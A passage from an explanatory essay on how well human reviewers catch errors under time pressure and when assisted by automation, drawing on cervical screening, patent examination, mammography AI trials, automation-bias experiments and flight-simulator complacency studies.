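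Six screeners are enough to show that D can fall, but too few to show how far it would fall elsewhere. Neither study had a comparison group, and the fastest phase always came last. The ThinPrep screeners also knew that colleagues would check every slide, which may have made them less careful. One screener called more slides abnormal in the second phase than in the first, and another called slightly more abnormal in the third than in the second, despite working faster. Misses also rose in the FocalPoint study, which makes a fall in D more credible, but Elsheikh's slides give inconsistent figures for the size of that rise.

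A review by Renshaw and Elsheikh, described in Elsheikh (2015), suggests that time pressure matters only past a certain point. It covered other studies that compared the imaging system with manual screening. Workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103, the imaging system helped screeners find more high-grade lesions, but above 103 it no longer did. These ranges come from different laboratories with different staff, so the cut-offs are rough.

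In 2011 Elsheikh's task force recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per screener a day, counted by the FDA's 2010 method, and that screeners fully review at least 15% of slides. The main US professional societies in the field endorsed the recommendations, but the legal limit stayed at 100 slides a day. By the same counting method, the ThinPrep screeners did about 66 slides a day at their usual speed and 83 at their fastest, so their detection seems to have worsened while they were still well below the legal limit.

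### The limit for AI-based screening

The 2010 count also applies to the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which the FDA authorised in 2024. Its AI algorithm examines a digital scan of the slide and shows the screener a gallery of suspicious cells, initially 30 images. Under FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, each review counts as half a slide, so a screener may do up to 200 in a day of at least eight hours. The manufacturer, Hologic, advertises this as an increase in "workload potential".

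The FDA's decision includes data on 12 screeners who used the system on 1,994 slides. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the slower screeners did not catch noticeably more abnormal slides. The fastest screener, with a median of 46 seconds, caught 92% of the abnormal slides. But skilled screeners may be both faster and more accurate, so we can't infer from this comparison what would happen if the same person had to speed up. The researchers also did not vary how many slides each person examined in a day. Between 31% and 39% of the slides at each site were abnormal, far more than in routine work.

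*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic mix of 1,500 consecutive cases, 87 of them originally diagnosed as abnormal. Two pairs, each with a screener and a pathologist, reviewed cases with Genius and with the older ThinPrep system, at least two weeks apart. Screeners averaged 65 seconds per case with Genius and 133 with ThinPrep. The pairs called 74 of the 87 abnormal cases abnormal with Genius and 66 with ThinPrep, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .126).

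They also raised more false alarms with Genius, calling 10.0% of all cases abnormal compared with 6.3%. Both sets of results imply a d′ of roughly 2.5 to 2.8, so the pairs seem to have discriminated about equally well but flagged more cases with Genius. That is still a good result in half the time. Two of the eight authors work for Hologic, but the main reason for caution is that the screeners were faster because the system had shortened the task, and nobody was hurrying them.

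At 65 seconds each, 200 cases would take 3.6 hours. The legal limit would then leave plenty of time per case, and the risk might come instead from the number of cases in a day, which neither study tested. A 2026 paper on introducing the system, summarised in CAP Today, calls for continued evaluation of quality and patient safety. Regulators have recently focused more on where screeners work. In September 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services announced that it would end remote review of digital cytology after six months, and the Association for Pathology Informatics and other professional groups objected.

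### Patent examiners after a promotion

Cervical screeners flag about a tenth of their slides, while patent examiners object to something in most applications. Examiners search earlier patents and publications, called prior art, to see whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law requires them to grant the patent unless they state a reason to refuse it, so examiners who run short of time will tend to grant patents they should have refused.

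Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested this with about 1.16 million US applications and nearly 9,000 examiners. The Patent Office allots more hours to applications in complex fields and fewer to senior examiners. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For a simple field such as compound tools, they get 19.7 and 10.2 hours. Each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10% to 15%.

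Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would not isolate the effect of the lost hours, because the people who stay and win promotion may have been more lenient from the start. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so the applications an examiner receives should not get better after promotion.

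Experience could also make examiners more lenient, but its effect can be estimated separately from that of promotion because examiners spend different lengths of time in each grade. Grant rates jumped at promotions and eventually fell again as examiners stayed in the same grade. Pay rises within a grade, which do not reduce the time examiners get per application, brought no similar jumps, so more money or seniority alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

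The table shows how an examiner's decisions changed between GS-7 and GS-14, as the allotted time fell by about half. Where there is a range, the smaller figure comes from a model that estimates the effect of experience separately.

| Measure | Overall average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | up 10 to 19 points |
| Rejections that cite obviousness, as a share of all types | 45% | down 5 points |
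| Prior art in granted patents that the examiner found | 55% | down 2 to 5 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan both allowed | 44% | down 7 points |

Examiners seem to have cut back on the slowest parts of the job. Rejections for obviousness, which often require an examiner to piece together several earlier documents, declined most. The share of prior art that came from the examiner is only a rough measure of search effort, partly because it covers only granted patents.

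For the evidence on validity in the last row, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. The 7-point fall in the foreign allowance rate is an average across all granted patents, so the gap for the additional patents must be much bigger. If these made up a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14, as the larger estimate roughly implies, the two foreign offices must have been about 28 points less likely to allow them than the rest.

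Promotions to the highest grades also free examiners from needing a colleague's sign-off, so they may grant more patents because nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, when formal supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors might still have relaxed informally, though it is hard to see why examiners who were merely slacking would cut back mainly on the rejections that take longest.

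We have to estimate D from the study's grant rates, because nobody knows which applications deserved refusal. For a rough figure, we can assume, as Frakes and Wasserman do, that examiners with enough time decide correctly. They estimate that the grant rate would fall by about 14 points, to 54%, if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7, which implies that 46% of applications deserve refusal. An examiner at GS-14 who grants 19 points more than at GS-7 would then refuse only 27 of every 46 applications that deserve it, giving a D of about 0.6. This is probably too low, since some junior examiners may refuse good applications and the 19-point estimate may include some effect of experience. Even so, it suggests that halving the time per item can greatly reduce detection, even when errors are common.

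Approval is often the default for reviewers of AI output too, because they can approve with a click but need time to explain an objection. If they run short of time, they are likely to approve too much.

### Three meanings of workload

"Workload" can mean the time a reviewer has for each item, the number of items reviewed in a day, or the hours worked without a break. A reviewer who examines w items in an H-hour day has H/w hours for each, so more items mean less time per item unless the working day gets longer.

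| Study | Time per item | Items per day | Hours without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsheikh and colleagues (ThinPrep) | Fell by about a quarter | Rose by about a third | Not varied |
| FocalPoint study | Fell by about a third | Rose by about half | Not varied |
| Murphy and colleagues | Fell by half with a different system | Not varied | Not varied |
| Frakes and Wasserman | Fell by about half | Expected output rose | Not varied |

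In the ThinPrep study, screeners finished the available slides early, so their screening time fell from 7.3 to 6.7 hours a day. Longer hours therefore can't explain the extra misses. Time per slide fell as the number of slides rose, so the study can't show which change caused them. The confusion about yeast on an earlier slide suggests that the number of slides may matter apart from the time spent on each.

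An experiment can change the time per item alone. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to judge whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. They had five seconds per image in some blocks of 100 and one second in others. Both groups became less cautious under time pressure, meaning they answered on less evidence. This differs from adopting a stricter criterion for calling a cell cancerous, because answering on less evidence can increase both misses and false alarms. Half of the images showed cancerous cells, and both answers took equal effort, whereas screeners and patent examiners can save time by passing an item.

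Giving reviewers breaks can leave them less time for each item. Suppose a reviewer examines 84 items in seven hours, or five minutes each. If the employer adds two half-hour breaks but still expects 84 items in the same seven hours, the time per item falls to about 4.3 minutes. The breaks might prevent performance from declining over long periods of work, a separate question that researchers have studied in mammography, but they could also make reviewers rush.

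A limit on the number of items has a similar weakness when some items take longer to review than others. Naito measures load as the number of outputs multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, much as the FDA's weights count slides that need a full review more heavily. By that measure, a reviewer who moves from 50 short summaries a day to 50 long contracts has a much heavier load, even though w is the same.

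## Mammography: time on task and AI assistance

Cervical screeners and patent examiners missed more when they had less time for each item. By contrast, specialists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) speed up of their own accord during a session, apparently with little or no loss of detection. They examine images of women without symptoms, about 1% of whom have cancer, and decide whom to recall for further tests. Missed cancers often cause symptoms within a few years, so researchers can count misses that would stay hidden in most kinds of review.

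### Two hundred cases in a session

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 1,069,566 women and 360 readers in the English screening programme. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 from symptoms within three years, so the programme as a whole caught about 81% of the cancers.

The researchers used time stamps to count how many women each reader had examined so far in a session, with a new session starting after 20 minutes without a decision. Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. Neither the number of cancers found per thousand women nor the share of cancers caught changed significantly. Most readers took more than two hours to examine 200 women. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the lower recall rate would spare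 about 28,400 of them unnecessary tests.

The result is still consistent with a modest fall in detection. The odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, the odds fall by about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

Readers might also have recalled fewer women late in a session because those women had fewer suspicious signs. The trial that produced the data makes it possible to check this. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally working through a batch of 30 to 50 women in the same order. If both tire towards the end, they will both perform worst on the same women. In a pilot at one centre, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, 2012) had found that readers recalled more women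 in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes the simple remedy that the trial tested. For each batch, software randomly chose whether the two readers viewed the cases in the same order or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, each reader would be freshest for different women, so the pair should disagree more often and catch more cancers between them. The researchers planned for about 1.1 million women, enough to detect a rise from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers detected per thousand women. Reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection, recalls or disagreements. However, the median batch had only 35 women, so the trial mainly tested short sessions.

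Reversing the order also separated a woman's place in the session from her risk of cancer, because the women one reader saw last were the ones the other saw first. Recall rates and reading times fell during the session in both directions. If the fall in recall had occurred because the later women looked healthier, readers working backwards would have recalled more women as they went on. To check whether quick readers with low recall rates had chosen the longest sessions, the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length and found the same pattern.

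These readers could look at each image for as long as they needed, within reason, and take breaks when they wanted, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had to catch a skip of the pointer as it happened. Laboratory studies suggest that this control over their pace may matter. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies of readers working through test sets. Detection fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans, which scrolled past at a fixed speed. It rose by 15 points over 27 mammograms and did not change significantly over 50. The tasks also differed in length and difficulty, so the fixed speed may not explain the difference.

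In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, which the 2024 mammography paper cites, performance showed little sign of declining over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but it did decline when the rate was high. A reviewer of AI output who has to clear a fixed queue by the end of the day may be more like the busy baggage screeners than the English mammogram readers.

### A small fall in Norway

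*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect in almost three million readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian programme and found a small fall in detection.

| | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,069,566 | 610,104 |
| Break that ends a session | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| False alarms | Recalls fell from 4.66% (start) to 3.24% (200th case) | Fell from 5.4% (10th case) to 3.9% (200th) |
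| Time per case | Mean fell from 73.7 seconds (start) to 55.1 (200th case) | Median fell from 35 seconds (10th case) to 23 (150th) |
| Cancers found | No significant change | Fell from 4.0 per thousand (10th case) to 3.6 (200th) |

The English row for false alarms includes the few women who did have cancer.

The share of cancers that Norwegian radiologists caught fell from 88.6% at the 10th case to 84.8% at the 200th. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and both figures are too high because Backmann and colleagues had no data on cancers that both radiologists missed.

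The order of cases in Norway was also less random. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per thousand among the first three cases in a session, almost twice the rate after the 66th. Backmann et al. think coworkers sometimes told radiologists about suspicious cases, and the radiologists read those first. They left the first three cases out of their main analysis. If radiologists still tended to read obvious cancers early among the remaining cases, later cancers would have been harder to spot, and detection would have fallen even without a loss of attention.

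The two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. In Norway, the number of cancers found per thousand fell by about 10% between the 10th and 200th cases, a drop well within the range consistent with the English data. The Norwegian figures also imply a d′ of about 2.8 at both points, so the radiologists seem to have become more reluctant to flag a mammogram without getting worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues similarly found a stricter criterion and no matching change in d′. They suggest that English readers initially recall so many women with only faint signs that a stricter criterion mostly reduces recalls of healthy women.

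Whether the change is harmful depends on how missed cancers are weighed against false alarms. At the 150th case, Norwegian radiologists found 0.3 fewer cancers and raised 11 fewer false alarms per thousand readings than at the 10th. That is about 37 false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed, and a second radiologist also read every case. Backmann and colleagues suggest sessions of about 60 to 70 cases, while Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers continue to 200 if they wish.

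### The same cancers at different prevalence

Neither study can show how many cancers the readers would have caught if cancers had been common. To test this, Evans and colleagues added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and nobody reported noticing that a case did not belong. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

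The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible, since all six laboratory readers found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The clinic figure comes from one reading of each of 50 cancers, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. In the laboratory, the radiologists also knew they were in an experiment, which could have made them more careful. A change of criterion probably explains only part of the gap. With the d′ implied by the clinic results, raising false alarms from 20% to 27% would have lowered misses to about 23%, rather than the observed 12%.

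A larger Swedish comparison had a similar result. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used routine screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the others. Three radiologists who later read this set recalled 81% and 33%, respectively. The three were not told how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised. They also lacked the earlier mammograms and medical histories that the original radiologists had. That may explain some of the extra false alarms, but probably not the extra detections, because having less information should make cancers harder to find.

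A reader's detection rate can therefore stay constant through a session and still be lower than it would be if cancers were common. Suppose a reader catches 70% of cancers in ordinary screening, from the first case to the 200th, but would catch 88% if half the women had cancer. Comparing early and late cases would show no fall, because cancers are equally rare throughout and the reader expects them to be rare from the start. One session does little to change this expectation, since at the English detection rate about three-quarters of batches of 35 women contain no cancer that screening will detect.

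Readers may still adjust a little as they read. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a run of normal mammograms lowers the expectation of finding a cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that time on task, like the rarity of targets in visual search, makes readers apply a stricter criterion for reporting a finding and stop searching sooner. Breaks partly reverse the change in recalls. English readers started with a recall rate of about 5% after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when starts after shorter breaks were included.

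Even if an organisation's reviewers catch errors as well late in the day as early on, D may still change when a better AI system makes errors rarer.

### When the AI is wrong

Many radiologists now review AI output as part of their job, because they see an AI system's opinion alongside the mammogram. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 27 radiologists corrected wrong suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system.

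The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the suggestions for the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we treat the suggestions as the output under review, the error rate was 30%, and D was about 0.2 for inexperienced radiologists and just under 0.5 for very experienced ones. Evidently, people can miss many errors even when errors are common, if they have first seen the system get everything right.

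The experiment probably overstates the harm. Diagnostic Imaging reports the limitation that the radiologists did not also rate the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. A rating also counted as wrong if it was one category off, even though such an error might not change the patient's care.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with a commercial AI system at least six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them, missing the cancer in 14 and marking a healthy breast as suspicious in the other 14.

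For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47, which suggests that they searched less when the AI had marked nothing in the right place. This difference seems too small to explain the whole fall. Readers may also have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

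The AI's false alarms did not mislead these readers. Unaided, they correctly cleared 21% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 39% when they used the AI. The AI therefore seems to have made them more reluctant to recall women in both groups of difficult cases. The AI-assisted round always came second, so repeating the test could explain some of this change.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar shift when their three radiologists reread the mixed set with AI. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where few women have cancer. The share of cancers the radiologists detected fell from 81% to 75%, and the share of healthy women they recalled fell from 33% to 14%. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. Their average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. An AI system with a strict threshold can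 make reviewers flag fewer cases too, even when errors are common in the work they review.

Other experiments show that AI advice can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with AI than without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that they detected 81.7% of the cancers without AI and 87.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reports that reading times were about the same.

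Reviewers can also give AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Radiologists moved towards the AI's answer, but by less than its accuracy warranted. They also treated its answer as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. If a faint shadow causes the radiologist and the AI to make the same mistake, their agreement should add little confidence. AI help improved diagnoses when the AI's predictions were very certain and made them worse when the predictions were uncertain.

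This is compatible with the mammography results, because people can give a good system too little weight on average and still repeat some of its mistakes. The value of assistance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that AI raises detection by 10 percentage points for the cancers it marks and lowers it by 32 points, as in Taib and colleagues' test, for those it misses. It will then increase the number of cancers found if it misses less than about 24% of all cancers. It missed 35% of the cancers in that test, but only because the researchers had selected cases where it failed.

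None of these experiments varied the AI's error rate while keeping the cases the same. They show that readers miss many of the AI's errors, but not how quickly D would change as those errors became rarer.

### One reader or two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women from a Swedish randomised trial of how AI affects detection under ordinary working conditions. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. Radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also see marks on suspicious areas.

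In a randomized trial, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (P = .031). In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women avoided a false alarm. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The counts make the gain in detection a little less impressive. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, but the number diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, fell only from 93 to 82. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers in total, like the control group, its detection rate would have been 76.9%. About half of the rise therefore came from finding extra cancers that did not surface within two years in the control group. Some of these would have appeared later,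 and early treatment may help those women, but others might never have caused harm. The fall in interval cancers could also be due to chance, although the trial did show that the AI-supported method was not much worse than the control method.

The sorting explains the reduction in readings. If a share s of women get two readers and the rest get one, the average is 1 + s readings per woman instead of 2. Knowt's *MASAI Trial*, a set of notes on the earlier analysis, lists 2,875 women with a score of 10, out of about 40,000 in the AI group at that stage. That puts s at about 7%, so readings should fall by 46%, close to the reported figure.

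Sorting explains why such a large cut in work might reduce detection only slightly, since 208 of the roughly 244 cancers found at that stage were in women with a score of 10. It can't explain why detection rose, because no woman in the AI group had more readers than she would have had in the control group. Suppose each radiologist independently catches half of all cancers, so that two catch 75%. If 80% of cancers have a score of 10, then two readers for those and one for the rest will catch 70%. If D were constant, the trial should have found slightly fewer cancers with AI.

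The radiologists must therefore have caught more cancers per reading, unless the difference was due to chance. The marks probably drew their attention to cancers they would have overlooked. They also knew from a score of 10 that cancer was much more likely. Screening found cancer in about 72 per thousand women in this group, compared with about five or six per thousand in ordinary screening. If radiologists respond to prevalence as they did in the studies by Evans and Al-Bazzaz, they would have searched these cases harder and needed less evidence to recall a woman. A lighter workload may also have helped. The trial introduced all of these changes together, so its results can't show how much each one contributed.

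The same reasoning suggests that detection could fall among women with lower scores. Only about one in a thousand of them had a cancer that radiologists found, and the single radiologist who read each case saw a reassuring score. A cancer that the AI had missed would be easy for the radiologist to miss too. This group has so few cancers that a lower D there would not necessarily outweigh the gain among high-risk women, and there is no sign in the trial's interval cancers that it did.

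Results from other countries make it more likely that the rise in detection is real. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand screenings with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and readers' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.7 without it, at about the same recall rate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that in South Korea, where a single reader examines each mammogram and AI did not replace a second one, detection was 5.70 per thousand with AI and 5.01 without it.

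The AI systems in these programmes were right often enough to help more than they harmed. But the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system could overlook a change in its performance after a software update (editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

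## Monitoring reliable automation: flight simulators and recruiters

The mammography experiments did not test whether people check a system less carefully when it is more accurate. To find out, researchers have to set the system's accuracy and count how many of its errors people catch. Psychologists were doing this in flight simulators by the early 1990s, after accident investigators had started to blame some incidents on pilots who relied too much on automation. The psychologists were looking for automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant.

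### Three tasks on one screen

The best-known experiments are in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which tested 40 people in all. An earlier report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives details of what appears to be the first experiment.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also watched four temperature and pressure gauges, and a computer did much of the work on this task.

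Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted off center. When the computer detected the fault, it turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

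In the constant-reliability condition, the computer caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of the participants and 9 of every 16 for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. For the last 20 minutes, the computer caught no faults.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every ten-minute block after that, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. When the computer stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. Both groups had caught most of the faults in training, when they watched the gauges without help.

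This difference can't be a low-prevalence effect. If the groups were evenly divided, as the report implies, the computer left an average of 4.5 faults per ten minutes for people to catch in both conditions. Within the constant-reliability group, whether the computer missed two faults or seven also made no significant difference. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarise the 1993 paper as finding the most complacency when reliability was both high and constant. But the 1992 report supports only the part about constancy, because people checked poorly when the computer's reliability was constant, even if it was low.

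However, the comparison between the two constant levels could easily have missed a real effect of accuracy, because each level would have had only six people if the groups were evenly divided.

In the other experiment in the 1993 paper, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the faults however reliable the computer was. Participants in the first experiment could evidently detect the faults but missed them because they were attending to other tasks. If this carries over to AI output, reviewers may be more likely to keep checking a reliable system when reviewing is their whole job than when they have other duties.

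### Comparing levels of reliability

Later experiments more often found that the accuracy of automation itself affects how well people detect its failures. Merritt and colleagues describe a 1993 study by May and others in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. Even at low reliability, they caught fewer than people who monitored without automation. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots under three reliability conditions and found that high, constant reliability made them worse at detecting malfunctions.

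In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Their monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, as they gained experience with it, and when a display took more thought to check. Parasuraman and colleagues had found a similar difference between tasks in a separate experiment, where people supervised one automated task while doing two others by hand. Participants reported half of the anomalies in the automated joystick task, but only a quarter of those in the more complicated fuel task.

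Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which seems to cover the same experiments as the 2007 paper, also reports that people who trusted the system more monitored it less well. Trust may have made them careless, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who miss a system's failures have less reason to distrust it.

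Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would notice a single failure in three sessions. This is closer to supervising a very good AI system, but it makes D hard to measure because each participant supplies only one hit or miss. If 10 out of 20 people catch the failure, the true detection rate could be from about 27% to 73%. Researchers also can't repeat the test on the same people, because anyone who has just caught a failure will probably be more alert to the next one.

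In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested a decision aid that gives advice, as many AI systems do. They asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The aid recommended one of the two vehicles, and was right on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. After each mission, participants learned whether the aid had been right.

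People with the more reliable aid decided faster and more accurately, but Gegoff and colleagues also associate high reliability with more misuse, which means accepting wrong advice. Showing people how the aid calculated its scores made them less likely to reject good advice from the less reliable aid, but it did not reduce misuse.

Overall accuracy can rise even as D falls, because a better system makes fewer errors. Suppose one aid is wrong 35% of the time and another 10%. If people catch none of the better aid's errors, 10 wrong answers in every 100 get through. Users of the worse aid would have to catch 25 of its 35 errors, or 71%, to match that. D therefore has to fall a long way before a more accurate system lets more errors through, although any fall reduces what the organisation gets for its spending on review.

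*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) found no effect of reliability on mind wandering, which is only one possible cause of missed errors. In the experiment, 16 people supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. It chose the wrong side for 27 of 67 groups of obstacles on one day and for only 5 on another. The researchers interrupted people 20 times per session to ask what they were thinking about. Participants trusted the better autopilot more and found it less demanding, but their minds wandered about as often with either (P = .52).

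Thoughts unrelated to the task did rise with time, from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of reliability, but it suggests that people can trust a system more without daydreaming more.

### How much checking is enough

These experiments show that people often miss a larger share of a system's errors when it is reliable, but they don't necessarily show complacency, which means checking less than one should. According to Merritt and colleagues, most definitions of complacency have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Researchers have often measured only the last part, by counting missed or late responses. Merritt and colleagues point out that inferring complacency from these errors is somewhat circular,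 because complacency is supposed to explain them.

The gauges in the 1992 experiment show why a standard is needed. A fault that the computer missed stayed visible for ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of these faults, and someone who glanced every ten seconds would catch them all. In ten minutes, the second person would glance 60 times and catch two faults with the more reliable computer (one per 30 glances) or seven with the less reliable one (about one per nine).

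Every glance takes attention away from the joystick and the fuel, so it makes sense to look less often when the computer is more reliable. Someone who does this will miss a larger share of its errors without being careless. To judge whether a person looked too rarely, we would need to know how much a glance harms the other two tasks and how much harm a missed fault does. The instructions didn't specify how to weigh these, because they told people both to focus on the other two tasks and to catch every fault the computer missed.

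In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey accepted part of this objection. According to Merritt and colleagues, the review treats complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. This shift may be rational, especially if the system is very reliable, but it can still cause people to notice errors late or miss them. Eye-tracking studies support this account. People who missed failures had looked less at the automated display, and moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem.

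This reply makes complacency easier to study, because researchers can measure where people look without first deciding where they should look. But it also means that "complacency" no longer implies criticism, as it normally does. A sensible shift of attention lowers D as much as a careless one does, so the review calculation has to allow for both. The distinction matters more when an organisation tries to raise D. If reviewers are dividing their time sensibly between two jobs, telling them to be more careful will only worsen their work on the other job.

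The 1992 experiment had no explicit standard for how much people should check, but its results offer a partial one. The variable-reliability group caught far more faults than the constant-reliability group, yet did not do significantly worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. The constant-reliability group could apparently have checked more with little harm to the other tasks, though perhaps with more effort. People allocating their attention sensibly should also have checked more when the computer missed seven faults than when it missed two, but there was no sign that they did. Both results suggest real complacency, but the groups were too small for either to be conclusive.

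A study in a review by MITRE (2021) fits less well with the idea of a shift in attention. Forty students monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Those more prone to complacency did worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had moved their attention to the manual tasks, their tracking should have been better. Questionnaire scores for complacency and proneness to boredom were also strongly correlated (r = 0.60), so some of these students may have paid less attention to everything.

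### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether professionals make less effort with a better AI system. In the simple model behind the experiment, a recruiter can either follow the AI's recommendation or make an effort they would rather avoid and get the right answer for certain. As the AI becomes more accurate, the effort is worthwhile less often, so the recruiter makes more mistakes with a fairly good AI than with a useless one. The assumption that effort guarantees the right answer is extreme, and Dell'Acqua notes that a more realistic version would weaken the result but not remove it.

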